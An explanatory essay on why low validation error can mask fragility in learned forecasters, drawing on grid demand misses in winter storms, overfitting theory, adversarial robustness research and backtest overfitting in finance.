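# Why low validation error can hide fragility in learned forecasters

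## What a validation error measures and what it leaves out

A learned forecaster is a model that predicts future or not yet observed values using parameters fitted to past data. Meteorologists use such models to predict tomorrow's temperature, health agencies to predict next week's flu cases, and grid operators to predict electricity demand. A grid operator has to decide today which power stations to start for tomorrow, so it runs a forecaster that takes in recent demand, the hour, the day of the week and a temperature forecast, and predicts demand in megawatts for each hour of the next day.

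Developers mostly choose and approve these models by one number, the validation error, which is the average loss on data they kept out of the fitting. The loss measures how far a single forecast fell from the outcome. A forecaster with a low validation error can still fail badly in use. S&P Global (2023) reported that demand forecasts missed by up to 9% when Winter Storm Elliott hit North America in December 2022, against a usual target of no more than 3%. PJM, one of the three largest US grid operators, underestimated its peak demand on 23 December by 8%. It explained that "the model had never seen the conditions that occurred on Dec. 23".

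### Splitting the past

Developers normally divide their data into three sets. They fit the parameters on the training data and use the validation data to make choices, such as which inputs to include, which architecture to keep and when to stop training. They save the test data for a single measurement of the final forecaster. The test error is the same average as the validation error, but computed on data that played no part in any choice. A dataset's role depends on how developers use it, whatever they call it. The guide *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out that a set someone watches to decide when to stop training is still development data. Developers often finish by refitting the chosen model on the training and validation data together, which leaves them with no independent measurement of the refitted model unless they still have an untouched test set.

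Data for forecasting should be split by date. Developers of a demand forecaster might fit on 2018 to 2022, validate on 2023 and test on 2024. Splitting the hours at random instead makes the model look much more accurate. *Validation beyond the random split*, a chapter of Stanford's MSE 125 course notes, fits a regression to US monthly retail sales, with last month's sales and the average of the past quarter as inputs. Under a random split, the model's R² (the share of the variation that it accounts for) is 0.907. When the same model is trained on the years before 2013 and tested on the later ones, it scores 0.378, while repeating the figure from the same month a year earlier scores 0.847. In the random split, the months on either side of a test month were mostly in the training set, so the model only had to fill gaps. A seasonal model in the same comparison fell only from 0.975 to 0.936.

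The calendar split fixes that problem, but a year of validation data contains only one winter, even though it has 8,760 hours. Repeating the split at several dates (rolling evaluation) adds more winters, though all of them are in the past.

### Loss functions and the forecasts that minimise them

The two usual losses are the squared error, (y − c)², and the absolute error, |y − c|, where c is the forecast and y the outcome. Their averages over the held-out cases are the mean squared error and the mean absolute error. A miss of 4 gigawatts counts sixteen times as much as a miss of 1 gigawatt under squared error, and four times as much under absolute error.

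The choice also determines which forecast is best. Suppose that, given everything known today, tomorrow evening's demand has a 90% chance of being 50 gigawatts and a 10% chance of being 70, because a cold front may arrive. For any forecast c, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[(Y − c)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − c)²

No forecast can change the variance, which is 36 here. The other part of the expected squared error is zero when c equals E[Y], the average of the possible outcomes given what is known at forecast time. This conditional mean is 52 gigawatts here, although demand will not be 52 gigawatts in either case. Under absolute error, the best forecast is the median, 50 gigawatts, which makes no allowance for the cold front.

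So a forecaster can be optimal under its loss and still fall 18 or 20 gigawatts short on the cold evening. A useless forecaster can also score well. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and compared two forecasters. One knew the process and gave the true conditional mean each day, while the other always answered 0.05. The informed forecaster had the lower squared error, 5.07 to 7.61, but the constant answer had a very slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97. The price distribution was heavily skewed, with a median less than half its mean, so the mean was the wrong summary for absolute error. When the informed forecaster switched to the median, her absolute error fell to 0.86.

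Grid operators don't weigh over-forecasts and under-forecasts equally. Too much capacity costs money, but too little can cause blackouts, so operators have reason to forecast high. According to the data vendor FactSet, peak-hour forecasts made by the three largest US operators before Winter Storm Fern in January 2026 were 5% to 12% above actual demand. *Post Event Report Winter Storm Fern* (2026), by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, attributes the overshoot on its grid partly to increased cloud cover. Storm forecasts can therefore be too high as well as too low, and neither of the standard losses weights these errors as an operator would.

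### What a held-out average guarantees

An average over held-out cases comes with a mathematical guarantee if the loss always lies between 0 and 1, the m held-out cases are independent draws from one process, and the developers fixed the forecaster before looking at them. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) gives the bound, known as Hoeffding's inequality: the probability that the held-out average differs from the true expected loss by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²m). Setting this bound to 5% and solving for ε gives a margin of √(ln 40 / (2m)), or about 0.014 with 10,000 cases. Held-out testing deserves its standing because the bound holds for any forecaster, however complicated, and needs no theory of how the forecaster works.

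Hourly demand violates the assumption of independence. If the forecaster runs low at 6 p.m. because a cold front came early, it will probably run low at 7 p.m. too, and the second miss adds little information. Fan, Jiang and Sun (2018) worked out the correction for Markov chains, processes in which the next state depends only on the present one, in *Hoeffding's lemma for general Markov chains and its applications to statistical learning*. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how slowly the influence of the chain's earlier states fades, and the effective number of independent cases is m divided by (1 + λ)/(1 − λ). One simple chain with λ = 0.96 keeps its present state each hour with probability 0.96 and otherwise draws a new one, so a state lasts about a day. The divisor is then 49, and 10,000 hours, nearly fourteen months of data, are equivalent to about 204 independent cases. With 200 cases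 the margin is about 0.10, seven times as wide as it would be if all 10,000 hours were independent.

The margin also depends on the assumption that the loss is bounded, and it grows in proportion to the loss's range. Squared error on demand has no natural upper bound. If the loss can reach 100 instead of 1, then 10,000 independent cases give a margin of about 1.4. The assumption cannot always be dropped. Fan and colleagues construct a dependent chain of normally distributed values for which no finite correction factor works.

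Even with unlimited data, a low validation error guarantees only a low expected loss under the process that generated the held-out cases. It doesn't guarantee a low loss in any particular kind of hour, or after the process changes. The guarantee also applies only to a forecaster fixed in advance, not to one selected for its low error on the validation data.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a developer compares two electricity demand forecasters on 1,000 validation days. Forecaster A has a squared error of 1 on 999 days and 100 on the remaining day, which is extremely cold. Forecaster B has a squared error of 1.15 every day. A's mean squared error is (999 + 100)/1000 = 1.099, so a developer who picks the forecaster with the lower validation error picks A. On the cold day, A's squared error is 87 times B's. Its error in megawatts is a little over 9 times B's, the square root of 87, which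 may be the difference between a narrow supply margin and a blackout.

A can have this problem without overfitting, which means fitting features of a particular data set that do not recur in new data. Its expected loss may be exactly 1.099, in which case a validation set of a million windows would give nearly the same figure. The ranking would still be fragile, because A's mean error is 1 + 99p, where p is the share of extreme days, and it passes B's 1.15 once p exceeds about 1 in 660. A modest rise in the frequency of severe cold, from 1 day in 1,000, would therefore make B the better choice on average as well. A validation set can also miss the problem entirely by chance. If extreme days occur independently with probability 1 in 1,000, about 37% of validation sets of this size contain none, and A's error on those sets is 1.

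Alison Silverstein, a consultant who used to work for the Texas and federal energy regulators, made the same complaint about grid operators' reliance on average percentage error. "What matters is not the mean but the misses," she told S&P Global.

In *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested three time-series foundation models on traffic speeds in the San Francisco Bay Area. These models are forecasters pretrained on many series from many fields and applied to new ones without further training. Their mean absolute error an hour ahead was about 3 miles per hour overall, but about 11 when traffic was shifting between free flow and congestion. In those periods, the worst model's 90% prediction intervals contained the true speed only 55% of the time. The overall error mostly reflects free-flowing traffic, which is easy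 to forecast and made up most of the sample.

Some of that error may come from the difficulty of the task rather than from fragility. A plain lookup of each sensor's past speeds had much the same error in the transitions, because nothing in the data showed which way speeds would change. *Beyond Model Ranking* (2025) argues more generally that the amount of exploitable information in a series changes over time, so an average over a test set mixes a model's weaknesses with the changing difficulty of the task. A high error in hard conditions is evidence against a forecaster only if another forecaster, given the same information, does better there, as B does better than A on the cold day. In the traffic data, no other forecaster did better on point forecasts, but the lookup did better on intervals, with ranges that contained the true speed in about 82% of the transitions.

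### Robustness, shift and three different questions

A forecaster's robustness is how little its error grows when its inputs or conditions differ from those on which its developers validated it, and fragility is the lack of robustness. A forecaster that is equally poor under all conditions is perfectly robust by this definition, so assessing its quality requires measuring the level of its error as well as the growth.

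A distribution shift is a difference between the process that produced the validation data and the one that produces the data the forecaster meets in use. It may only change how often certain conditions occur, like the extra cold days that put B ahead of A. It may also change the regime, a period or condition in which the relations between the variables stay roughly constant. During the energy crisis of winter 2022–23, French electricity demand fell 10% below its historical trend, according to *Forecasting time series with constraints* (2025). A forecaster that had learned from earlier winters how much power a cold evening takes would have predicted too much demand, even on evenings with ordinary temperatures.

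Three questions about a forecaster's error are easy to run together:

- How large is it on average, over data like the validation data?
- How large is it under a named other condition, such as a week of record cold or a dead temperature sensor?
- How large can it get over every input in some stated set?

Average error may be the right measure for a trader who settles every hour and whose losses grow steadily with the error. For an engineer who has to prevent blackouts, it is a poor substitute for the expected error in a given scenario or the worst-case error. Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026) argue in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* that fifteen years of forecasting benchmarks have refined the measurement of average error without changing what they measure. They propose reporting expected loss conditional on a described scenario and its severity. Worst-case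 error is meaningful only for a stated set of inputs, because the squared error of most forecasters has no maximum when the inputs are unrestricted.

### The argument in four premises

The case against reading robustness off a validation error runs as follows.

1. A validation error estimates average loss on data like the validation data.
2. Use brings inputs that are rare in that data or absent from it.
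3. Forecasters with equal validation error differ widely on such inputs.
4. Choosing the lowest validation error does not favour the forecasters that hold up.

Therefore a low validation error is weak evidence of robustness.

A low validation error provides little evidence about whether a forecaster is fragile or robust.

The first premise is close to a definition, and the mathematics above supports it, with the qualifications already given. Winter Storm Elliott is a fair example of the second. MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, found no December day in its records with temperatures close to those expected on 23 December, and its peak forecast missed by 5.5%. New England's operator forecast its peak almost exactly, but temperatures there were closer to normal and customers rely less on electric heating. The demand models were only partly responsible for the errors.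 MRO's *Winter Storm Elliott report highlights reliability impact*, a regional reliability body's summary of the official inquiry, puts the average error for 23 and 24 December at just under 10%. It lists inaccurate weather forecasts and changed consumer behaviour among the causes, along with the lack of historical data on extreme cold during a holiday period.

Unusual conditions do not always increase forecast error much. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) examined 113,376 hourly predictions of Californian demand and found that the mean error was only 3.4% higher when the temperature was above 30 °C. The predictions come from overlapping 48-hour forecasts, so they amount to far fewer independent cases, but they show no sign of a collapse in accuracy. Hot days are also common in Californian data, unlike a record drop in temperature over a holiday weekend.

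The dispute is mainly over the last two premises, especially the fourth. If the forecasters that were most accurate on ordinary data were regularly the ones that stayed accurate on other data, validation error would be a good guide to robustness, whatever the reason. The evidence so far is mixed. In *TS-Fault* (2026), a benchmark that feeds forecasters structured faults, the model with the second-lowest error on clean data performed worst under the faults, and several middling models were the most robust. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026) reports a contrary result for electricity demand in Texas. One neural network, an LSTM, had an average error of 2.20% overall and 4.30% on the events that a statistical filter flagged as extreme. Another, a Transformer, had 1.41% overall and 1.30% on the extreme events, so choosing by average error would have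 picked the more robust of the two.

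## Overfitting to the training data, and the part a held-out set misses

When a forecaster with a good record fails in use, people often suspect overfitting. Developers hold data out of training to catch overfitting, and this usually works. But a held-out set can miss one kind of overfitting, and a model can also be fragile without overfitting.

### Bias, variance and the gap between two errors

A simple forecaster predicts tomorrow's 6 p.m. demand by averaging demand on the k past days with the most similar temperature. In this example, demand is a smooth function of temperature plus unpredictable noise with a variance σ² of 1 squared gigawatt. With k = 1, the forecaster copies the most similar day, so its training error is zero because each training day is most similar to itself. On a new day its expected squared error is 2, with 1 from the new day's noise and 1 from the copied noise. With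 k = 10, the training error is 0.9 and the validation error is 1.1. As long as the k days are similar enough to share the same true average, the training error is σ²(1 − 1/k) and the validation error is σ²(1 + 1/k), a gap of 2σ²/k.

A very large k causes the opposite problem. The forecaster then averages freezing days with mild ones and predicts too little demand whenever it is cold. The bias-variance decomposition separates the two problems:

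E[(Y − f̂(x))²] = σ² + (E[f̂(x)] − f(x))² + Var(f̂(x))

Here f(x) is the conditional mean and f̂(x) is the forecast of a model fitted to a randomly drawn training set. The middle term, the squared bias, measures how far the forecast is from the truth on average over training sets. The last term, the variance, measures how much the forecast changes from one training set to another. The variance is 1 when k = 1 and 0.1 when k = 10. In classical overfitting, the variance is the problem. The model has fitted noise peculiar to its training data, its training error is far below its validation error, and a smoother model would do better on new data.

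A developer who tries many values of k and keeps the one with the lowest validation error will reject k = 1, because the validation days contain new noise that the model could not have copied. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, fitted several methods to 80 noisy points from a smooth curve. Copying the nearest point gave a squared error of 0.534 against the true curve, while a smooth local fit gave 0.072, a difference large enough for any reasonable validation set to show.

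Theory also suggests that held-out data should catch most overfitting when a model has few inputs. *Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) studies kernel methods, which forecast by weighting past cases by their similarity to the present one, and the kernels that describe very wide neural networks. It proves that if common versions of these methods fit the training data more closely than the noise should allow, their excess error on new data stays above a fixed multiple of the noise variance, however much data there is. The proof assumes a fixed number of inputs and covers only fitted functions that are not unusually spiky.

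### Fitting the noise at almost no cost

Large neural networks often fit their training data exactly, including the wrong labels, and still have a low test error. Researchers call this benign overfitting. When outcomes are noisy, a gap remains between training and validation error, because the training error is zero and no model can expect a validation error below the noise variance, σ². But the validation error is close to that minimum, so a developer who compares models by validation error has no reason to reject the overfitted one.

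Suppose a classifier has to label numbers between 0 and 1. The true label is the same everywhere, but 50 training points, scattered at random, carry the wrong label. The classifier repeats the wrong label within one millionth of each of those points and is right everywhere else. These 50 intervals have a total width of 50 × 0.000002 = 0.0001, so the classifier is wrong on 0.01% of inputs. A validation set of 10,000 correctly labelled cases would contain one error on average.

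Now suppose someone can move each input by up to 0.01. An input is safe only if all 50 mislabelled points fall outside a window of width 0.02 around it, which has a probability of about 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36. The other 64% of inputs lie within 0.01 of a spike, so a change of that size can make the classifier fail on them.

The change has to be chosen deliberately, though, because inputs shifted at random by up to 0.01 still land in a spike only about once in 10,000 times. An attacker could exploit the spikes, but a reading from a slightly noisy thermometer would almost never land in one. The spikes greatly increase the worst-case error but barely change the average error under random noise.

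Haas and colleagues show that, with a fixed number of inputs, overfitting can be benign only if the fitted function has very large derivatives, which means it must have spikes of some sort. They built such networks by adding a tiny, rapid wave to the activation function, the simple curve that each unit applies to its input. The wave fitted the noise while the rest of the network learned the signal.

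### What theory and experiments say about memorised noise

In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) turned the spike argument into a theorem about classifiers. They assume that much of the data falls into a limited number of small clusters, that each cluster has a single true label, and that random errors flip some of the training labels. With enough training data, every cluster contains a mislabelled example. Any classifier that fits all the labels, whatever its design, then fails on every input in those clusters if an opponent may move the input by the width of a cluster. For 100 equally likely clusters and 1% of labels flipped, their formula requires about 76,000 examples for 95% certainty.

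Their experiments used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. As they randomised more of the training labels, the error under small deliberate changes to the images jumped, while the ordinary test error grew much more slowly. When they randomised 15% of the labels, ordinary training fitted every label. Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to make the model fail, left 997 training examples misclassified, 994 of which had randomised labels. This is good evidence that adversarial training avoids fitting some noise. But 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images is 9,000, so the adversarially trained network must still have fitted most of the wrong labels.

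Sanyal and colleagues say that image classifiers are much more vulnerable in practice than memorised label noise alone would make them. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) removes the assumption about clusters and works out how much data the general theorem needs. For MNIST, with 784 pixels per image, it needs more than 10⁷⁸⁴ images, although the effect is clear with 50,000. The paper also proves that no theorem covering all classifiers and all data could do much better. The way networks learn must therefore spread the damage from each wrong label well beyond a narrow region around it.

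The kind of label noise also affects robustness. Human annotators had mislabelled about 9% of one version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A network that fitted these errors was almost as robust as one trained on clean labels, whereas the same rate of uniformly random errors reduced robustness more. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that people mostly mislabel unusual pictures, so their errors affect few similar ones.

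Forecasters predict quantities, so results on regression bear on them more directly. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, analysed linear models with more coefficients than training cases. Many sets of coefficients then fit the data exactly, and the standard choice is the set with the smallest sum of squares, written ‖θ̂‖². If an opponent can shift the inputs by a vector of length α, the resulting risk satisfies

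R_adv ≥ α²·E‖θ̂‖² + R_std

where R_std is the ordinary expected error in excess of the unavoidable noise. Fitting noise makes the coefficients larger, so R_adv can be huge while R_std is tiny.

Suppose a linear demand forecaster has one useful input and a million useless ones, each with a standard deviation of 0.001, and is fitted exactly to 1,000 days of data whose noise has a variance of 1. The fit spreads the noise from those days across the coefficients of the useless inputs. On a new day, this adds only about 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.001 to the expected squared error. But the squared coefficients sum to about 1,000. If an opponent moves every useless input by a tenth of its standard deviation, in the direction given by the sign of its coefficient, the forecast shifts by about 2.5 gigawatts. Moves of the same size in random directions typically shift it by 0.003 gigawatts.

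Hao and Zhang prove that, as the training data grows, the ordinary risk of such a model goes to zero while its worst-case risk grows without limit. They assume independent training cases, a robust true relation, noise that does not shrink too fast, and many weak input directions over which the noise can spread. Under further conditions, ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, cannot make both risks small at any penalty strength. This trade-off disappears if a few inputs carry nearly all the information, since a developer could drop the rest. Without noise, a model that fits the data exactly stays robust. Hao and Zhang also extend the main result to very wide two-layer networks whose weights barely change during training.

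Peng and Yang have the most general result for regression, covering every method that fits the training outcomes very closely, provided that the true curve is smooth and the inputs are spread fairly evenly. For small shifts of size r, with n training points and d inputs, the worst-case risk of such a method is the lowest that any method can guarantee plus a term proportional to n·rᵈ. This term reflects roughly how many training points lie within distance r of a typical input, and the method has memorised the noise in each of them. More data therefore makes the forecaster less robust, which they call the curse of sample size. A method that stays far enough from the training outcomes, by a margin that grows slowly with n, avoids the added term.

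In their simulation, the smooth fit's error rose from 0.072 to 0.158 when an opponent could shift the input by 0.05, on a range from −2 to 2. They then altered this fit only at the training points, so that it passed within 0.3 of every outcome. Its ordinary error was still 0.072, but its error under the shift rose to 0.489. Another method, which fits the data exactly and is known to be near-optimal on ordinary error, had an error of 0.093 without the shift and 0.827 with it. This supports the premise that models with equal validation error can differ widely under other conditions, though the altered fit is a mathematical construction that no forecaster would use, and the shifts are the worst possible.

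Fitting noise does not always do this damage. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) proves that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy data and still have near-optimal ordinary and worst-case risk, if the perturbations are moderate. Hao and Zhang consider this consistent with their own result because the 2021 result concerns low levels of noise.

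### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training can overfit without raising the standard test error. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained image classifiers this way and tracked both the standard error on unaltered test images and the robust error on test images that an attack had altered within a fixed limit. On CIFAR-10, the robust error fell to a low of 43.2% about halfway through training, then climbed to 51.4%. Over the same period, the standard error fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%. A developer who watched only the standard error would have kept training and ended up with a less robust model.

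They found robust overfitting on all four image datasets they tried, though it sometimes showed up in the standard error too. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the robust error rose from 62.7% to 85.5% and the standard error from 37.0% to 50.5%.

A developer can catch the problem with a held-out set by measuring robust error on it instead of standard error. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, measured the robust error on them and stopped training at its lowest point. The resulting model had a robust test error of 46.9%, against 46.7% for the best model they could have picked by looking at the test set. Both figures come from a smaller network. None of the other remedies they tried, when used alone, did better than early stopping.

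Later work has mostly tried to explain the effect. In *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Li and Li (2023) describe a classifier with two parts. One part classifies ordinary inputs well but is fragile. The other memorises a small ball around each training example and gives the right label everywhere inside it. The combined classifier has low error on unaltered inputs and near-zero error on altered training examples, but it fails on altered versions of new inputs. Li and Li assume that the classes are well separated and that a fragile but accurate classifier of moderate size exists. Adding the balls then takes a number of extra parameters roughly proportional to the number of training examples times the number of input features, whereas a classifier that is robust on new data can need exponentially many parameters in the worst case. They also prove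 that adversarial training of a small network on artificial data leads to the memorising solution.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting is more severe when training allows larger changes to the images, and fairly mild when it allows only small ones. Researchers disagree about whether the problem is solved. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes it to the usual mathematical formulation of adversarial training and reports that a different formulation eliminated the problem in its experiments. But *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes it as a central failure mode and says that early stopping and weight averaging only partly help.

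### Patterns that are predictive but easily disturbed

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that models are often fragile because they use patterns that recur in new data, whereas the work on memorised noise attributes fragility to fitting patterns that do not. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the true label on new data, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed change to the input. Some features are useful but not robustly useful, and ordinary training favours features that predict well regardless of how easily someone could disturb them.

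In their main experiment, they picked a new class at random for each CIFAR-10 training image. They altered the image very slightly, so that an ordinary trained network assigned it to the new class, and relabelled it to match. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They then trained a fresh network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

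If the alterations had only exploited quirks of the first network, the new network should have scored about 10%, the rate for guessing among ten classes. It scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. The tiny alterations therefore contained information about what cats and dogs look like in new photographs. In a harder version, a fixed rule determined the new label from the old one, so that every dog, for example, became a cat. The visible content of the images then consistently pointed to the wrong class, and the network still scored 43.7%.

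In a reply, the researcher Gabriel Goh found that random relabelling lets a little information from the robust features leak into the new labels, enough for a small amount of test accuracy. Leakage cannot explain the 43.7% in the harder version, because relying on robust features would lower the score under its fixed relabelling rule.

Preetum Nakkiran constructed alterations that fool a network but that a new network learns nothing useful from. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that predictive features are one source of fragility. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) builds on the same distinction and calls alterations like Nakkiran's "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights.

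Other critics question what the features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are small parts of things people also recognise, such as a dog's nose. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test, whether a model can learn good general representations from these features alone, and concludes that they fall short of real features. These criticisms limit the theory's scope but do not refute its central result. A network trained on labels that look wrong to any person did well on new, correctly labelled photographs, and it could not have done so by memorising noise.

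Forecasters can have the same weakness. Suppose a region's wind power depends on the difference in air pressure between two weather stations, and each hectopascal of difference adds 500 megawatts. The two pressures rise and fall together by tens of hectopascals, while the difference varies by only a few. The best possible forecaster multiplies the difference by 500, and unlimited data would not change that. If one barometer reads 2 hectopascals too high, the forecast is off by 1,000 megawatts, even though each reading looks normal. Validation data from working barometers would not reveal this weakness. An ordinary instrument fault is enough to trigger it, without the opponent that the spikes require.

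Ilyas and colleagues prove something similar for a simple model with two classes of normally distributed data. The model is vulnerable when the data varies much less in some directions than in others, because a change that looks small to an observer can be large relative to the data's variation in those directions. Adversarial training makes the model rely less on those directions, but may reduce its accuracy.

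### Three sources of fragility, and which of them apply to forecasters

These results separate three situations that people tend to lump together as overfitting.

| | Training error | Validation error | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting that validation shows | Far below the validation error | Higher than a smoother model's | Choosing the model by validation error |
| Overfitting that validation does not show | Far below the validation error | Close to the best attainable | Stopping well short of an exact fit |
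| Fragility without overfitting | Can equal the validation error | Close to the best attainable | Different inputs or a different training objective |

Only the first two are overfitting in the sense of fitting features that do not recur. More data of the same kind does not fix the third, because the fragile pattern does occur in that data.

Most of the evidence on the last two comes from classifiers. The experiments by Sanyal, Rice, Ilyas and their respective colleagues all used images, and robust overfitting arises only in adversarial training, which developers don't usually use to fit forecasters. A forecast, unlike a classification, can be slightly wrong, so a small disturbance need not matter much. But forecasters are more exposed to noise, because it affects nearly every outcome in their training data, whereas only some of a classifier's training labels are wrong. A forecaster that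 fits its training data exactly therefore memorises noise at nearly every point.

The theorems of Hao and Zhang and of Peng and Yang do concern numerical predictions. They assume independent training cases, which hourly demand violates, and they measure damage by the worst possible shift in the inputs. They also require a nearly exact fit, which a developer can check for by comparing training and validation error. If the two are close, the forecaster has not memorised much noise. For forecasters that pass this check, fragility without overfitting is the more serious concern. Finding out how much it matters in practice requires tests that disturb the inputs of real forecasters, because the image experiments cannot settle the question.

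## Overfitting to the validation set by repeated selection

Developers can also overfit the validation data by trying many forecasters on it and keeping the one with the lowest error. This can happen even if no forecaster was trained on the validation data, because choosing between them is a kind of fitting. Every set of inputs, architecture, random seed and stopping point they compare counts as another candidate.

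### The best of 100 equal forecasters

Suppose a developer compares 100 demand forecasters, each with an expected loss of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in its loss on a single case. The validation set is equivalent to 200 independent cases, so chance shifts each forecaster's validation error by an amount with a standard deviation of 1/√200, or about 0.07. If these shifts are independent across forecasters, the lowest of the 100 validation errors will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations, or 0.18, below 1. A developer who selects the forecaster with the lowest error will therefore report about 0.82 on average, even though its expected loss is 1.

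The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 0.11 for the best of 10 to 0.34 for the best of a million. It shrinks with more validation data, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of independent cases.

In this example, the only harm from selection is a misleading validation error, since any other candidate would have done equally well in use. When candidates differ, selection helps, but less than it seems to. If their expected losses also have a standard deviation of 0.07, the winner's validation error will be about 0.25 below the average candidate's expected loss, and half of that gap will be a real reduction in expected loss. If the standard deviation of their expected losses is only 0.02, the gap will be 0.18, of which about 0.014 will be real.

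Real candidates are rarely independent. Two versions of the same network will both miss the evening when a large factory shuts without warning, and luck shared by all candidates doesn't affect which one is selected. If every pair of validation errors has a correlation of ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.9 reduces it from 0.18 to about 0.06. The adversarially trained networks of Rice and colleagues fit this pattern, since successive versions of one network are very similar and choosing the stopping point on the test set itself gained almost nothing.

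Serial correlation in the data makes the bias larger, because it leaves fewer independent cases. In the earlier example of a slowly changing process, a developer who treated all 10,000 hours as independent would expect the best of 100 forecasters to look about 0.025 too good, but the actual bias is seven times that.

An untouched test set gives an unbiased measurement of the selected model's error, no matter how many candidates the developers compared on the validation set. If they then change the model in response to the result, the same test set no longer gives an unbiased measurement.

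### Trading strategies that worked only in the past

Much of the evidence on this problem comes from finance, where a researcher can simulate thousands of trading rules on past prices with little effort. These simulations are called backtests, and researchers usually score them by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return in excess of a risk-free investment, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns and annualized. Many trading rules only determine when to buy or sell and don't forecast a number, but selecting among them creates the same bias as selecting among forecasters.

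Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, worked out how good the best of N worthless rules will look. If a rule has no skill, its Sharpe ratio measured over y years is roughly normal, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√y. The expected Sharpe ratio of the best of N independent rules is then approximately

(1/√y) · [(1 − γ)·Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ·Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))]

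where Z⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. With two years of data, a researcher who tries seven worthless rules can expect the best to have a Sharpe ratio of 1. With five years of data, it takes 45.

They also simulated about four years of daily prices as a random walk, which no rule can predict. They searched 8,800 monthly trading rules that differed in the day of entry, the holding period, the loss that would trigger an exit, and whether they bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard significance test, applied to that rule as if it were the only one tried, gave a probability of less than 1% that its true Sharpe ratio was below zero.

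The formula gives about 1.9 for 8,800 independent rules over four years and about 1.27 for 100. One simulated price series is a rough guide, but the lower figure makes sense because a rule that buys on the 11th trading day of the month shares most of its gains and losses with one that buys on the 12th.

Selection can also make later performance worse. Bailey and colleagues simulated strategies whose cumulative profits tend to drift back towards a fixed level. The strategies with the best results in the first half of the data did worst in the second, because their profits had risen furthest above that level. This result depends on the assumed drift, which has no obvious equivalent in demand or temperature forecasting.

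*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) proposes a way to measure the problem when researchers have kept the results of every candidate. The method cuts the history into equal blocks, say 16, and forms every possible choice of eight, which gives 12,870 splits. In each split, it finds the best candidate on the chosen eight blocks and ranks it against the others on the remaining eight. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which that candidate falls below the median on the remaining blocks. It was 74% in one of the paper's examples and about 4% for a real investment strategy.

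The method fails if researchers hide their unsuccessful trials. It also draws all its splits from one history, so a strategy that relies on a condition that held throughout, such as falling interest rates, can pass easily and still be fragile.

Bailey and colleagues criticise ordinary held-out tests for ignoring the number of trials. That criticism is fair when researchers return to the held-out data after each attempt, but a single measurement on untouched data needs no correction for the number of trials. Their more practical objection is that financial researchers already know roughly what markets did in the held-out years, and can design strategies to suit those years without running any test.

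Investment strategies tend to perform worse in live trading than in backtests. The investment firm Alpha Architect (2018) describes research on 215 strategies developed and promoted by global investment banks, which found that performance fell by a median of 73% once the strategies went live. Overfitting would produce such a decline, but so would market changes or other traders copying the strategies.

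*All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell et al., 2016) has data that separate these explanations better. It compares backtests of 888 algorithms, written by users of Quantopian, an online platform for developing trading algorithms, with the algorithms' performance on at least six months of later market data. The backtest's Sharpe ratio accounted for less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance.

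That number alone doesn't prove overfitting. A Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4, so even someone who knew each algorithm's true skill would predict it poorly. If the true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, they would explain only about 11% of the variation in measured ratios. Stronger evidence is that the more backtests a user had run while developing an algorithm, the further its later performance fell short of its backtest. Selection would produce this pattern, but a general change in the markets would not obviously do so.

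### Choosing the datasets instead of the model

Researchers normally compare a new forecasting method with older ones on a handful of public datasets. Even if they never tune the method on the test data, they can make it look better by choosing which datasets to report. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this choice can help.

They ran 13 methods on a common pool of benchmark datasets, which included retail sales, tourism and road traffic. Seven of the methods were classical, such as exponential smoothing, which forecasts from weighted averages of past values, and six were neural networks. For each method, they then looked for the selection of datasets on which it ranked highest. With four datasets, which they describe as typical of published studies, 46% of the methods (6 of the 13) could come first and 77% could finish in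 the top three. A pool of 13 datasets contains 715 possible sets of four.

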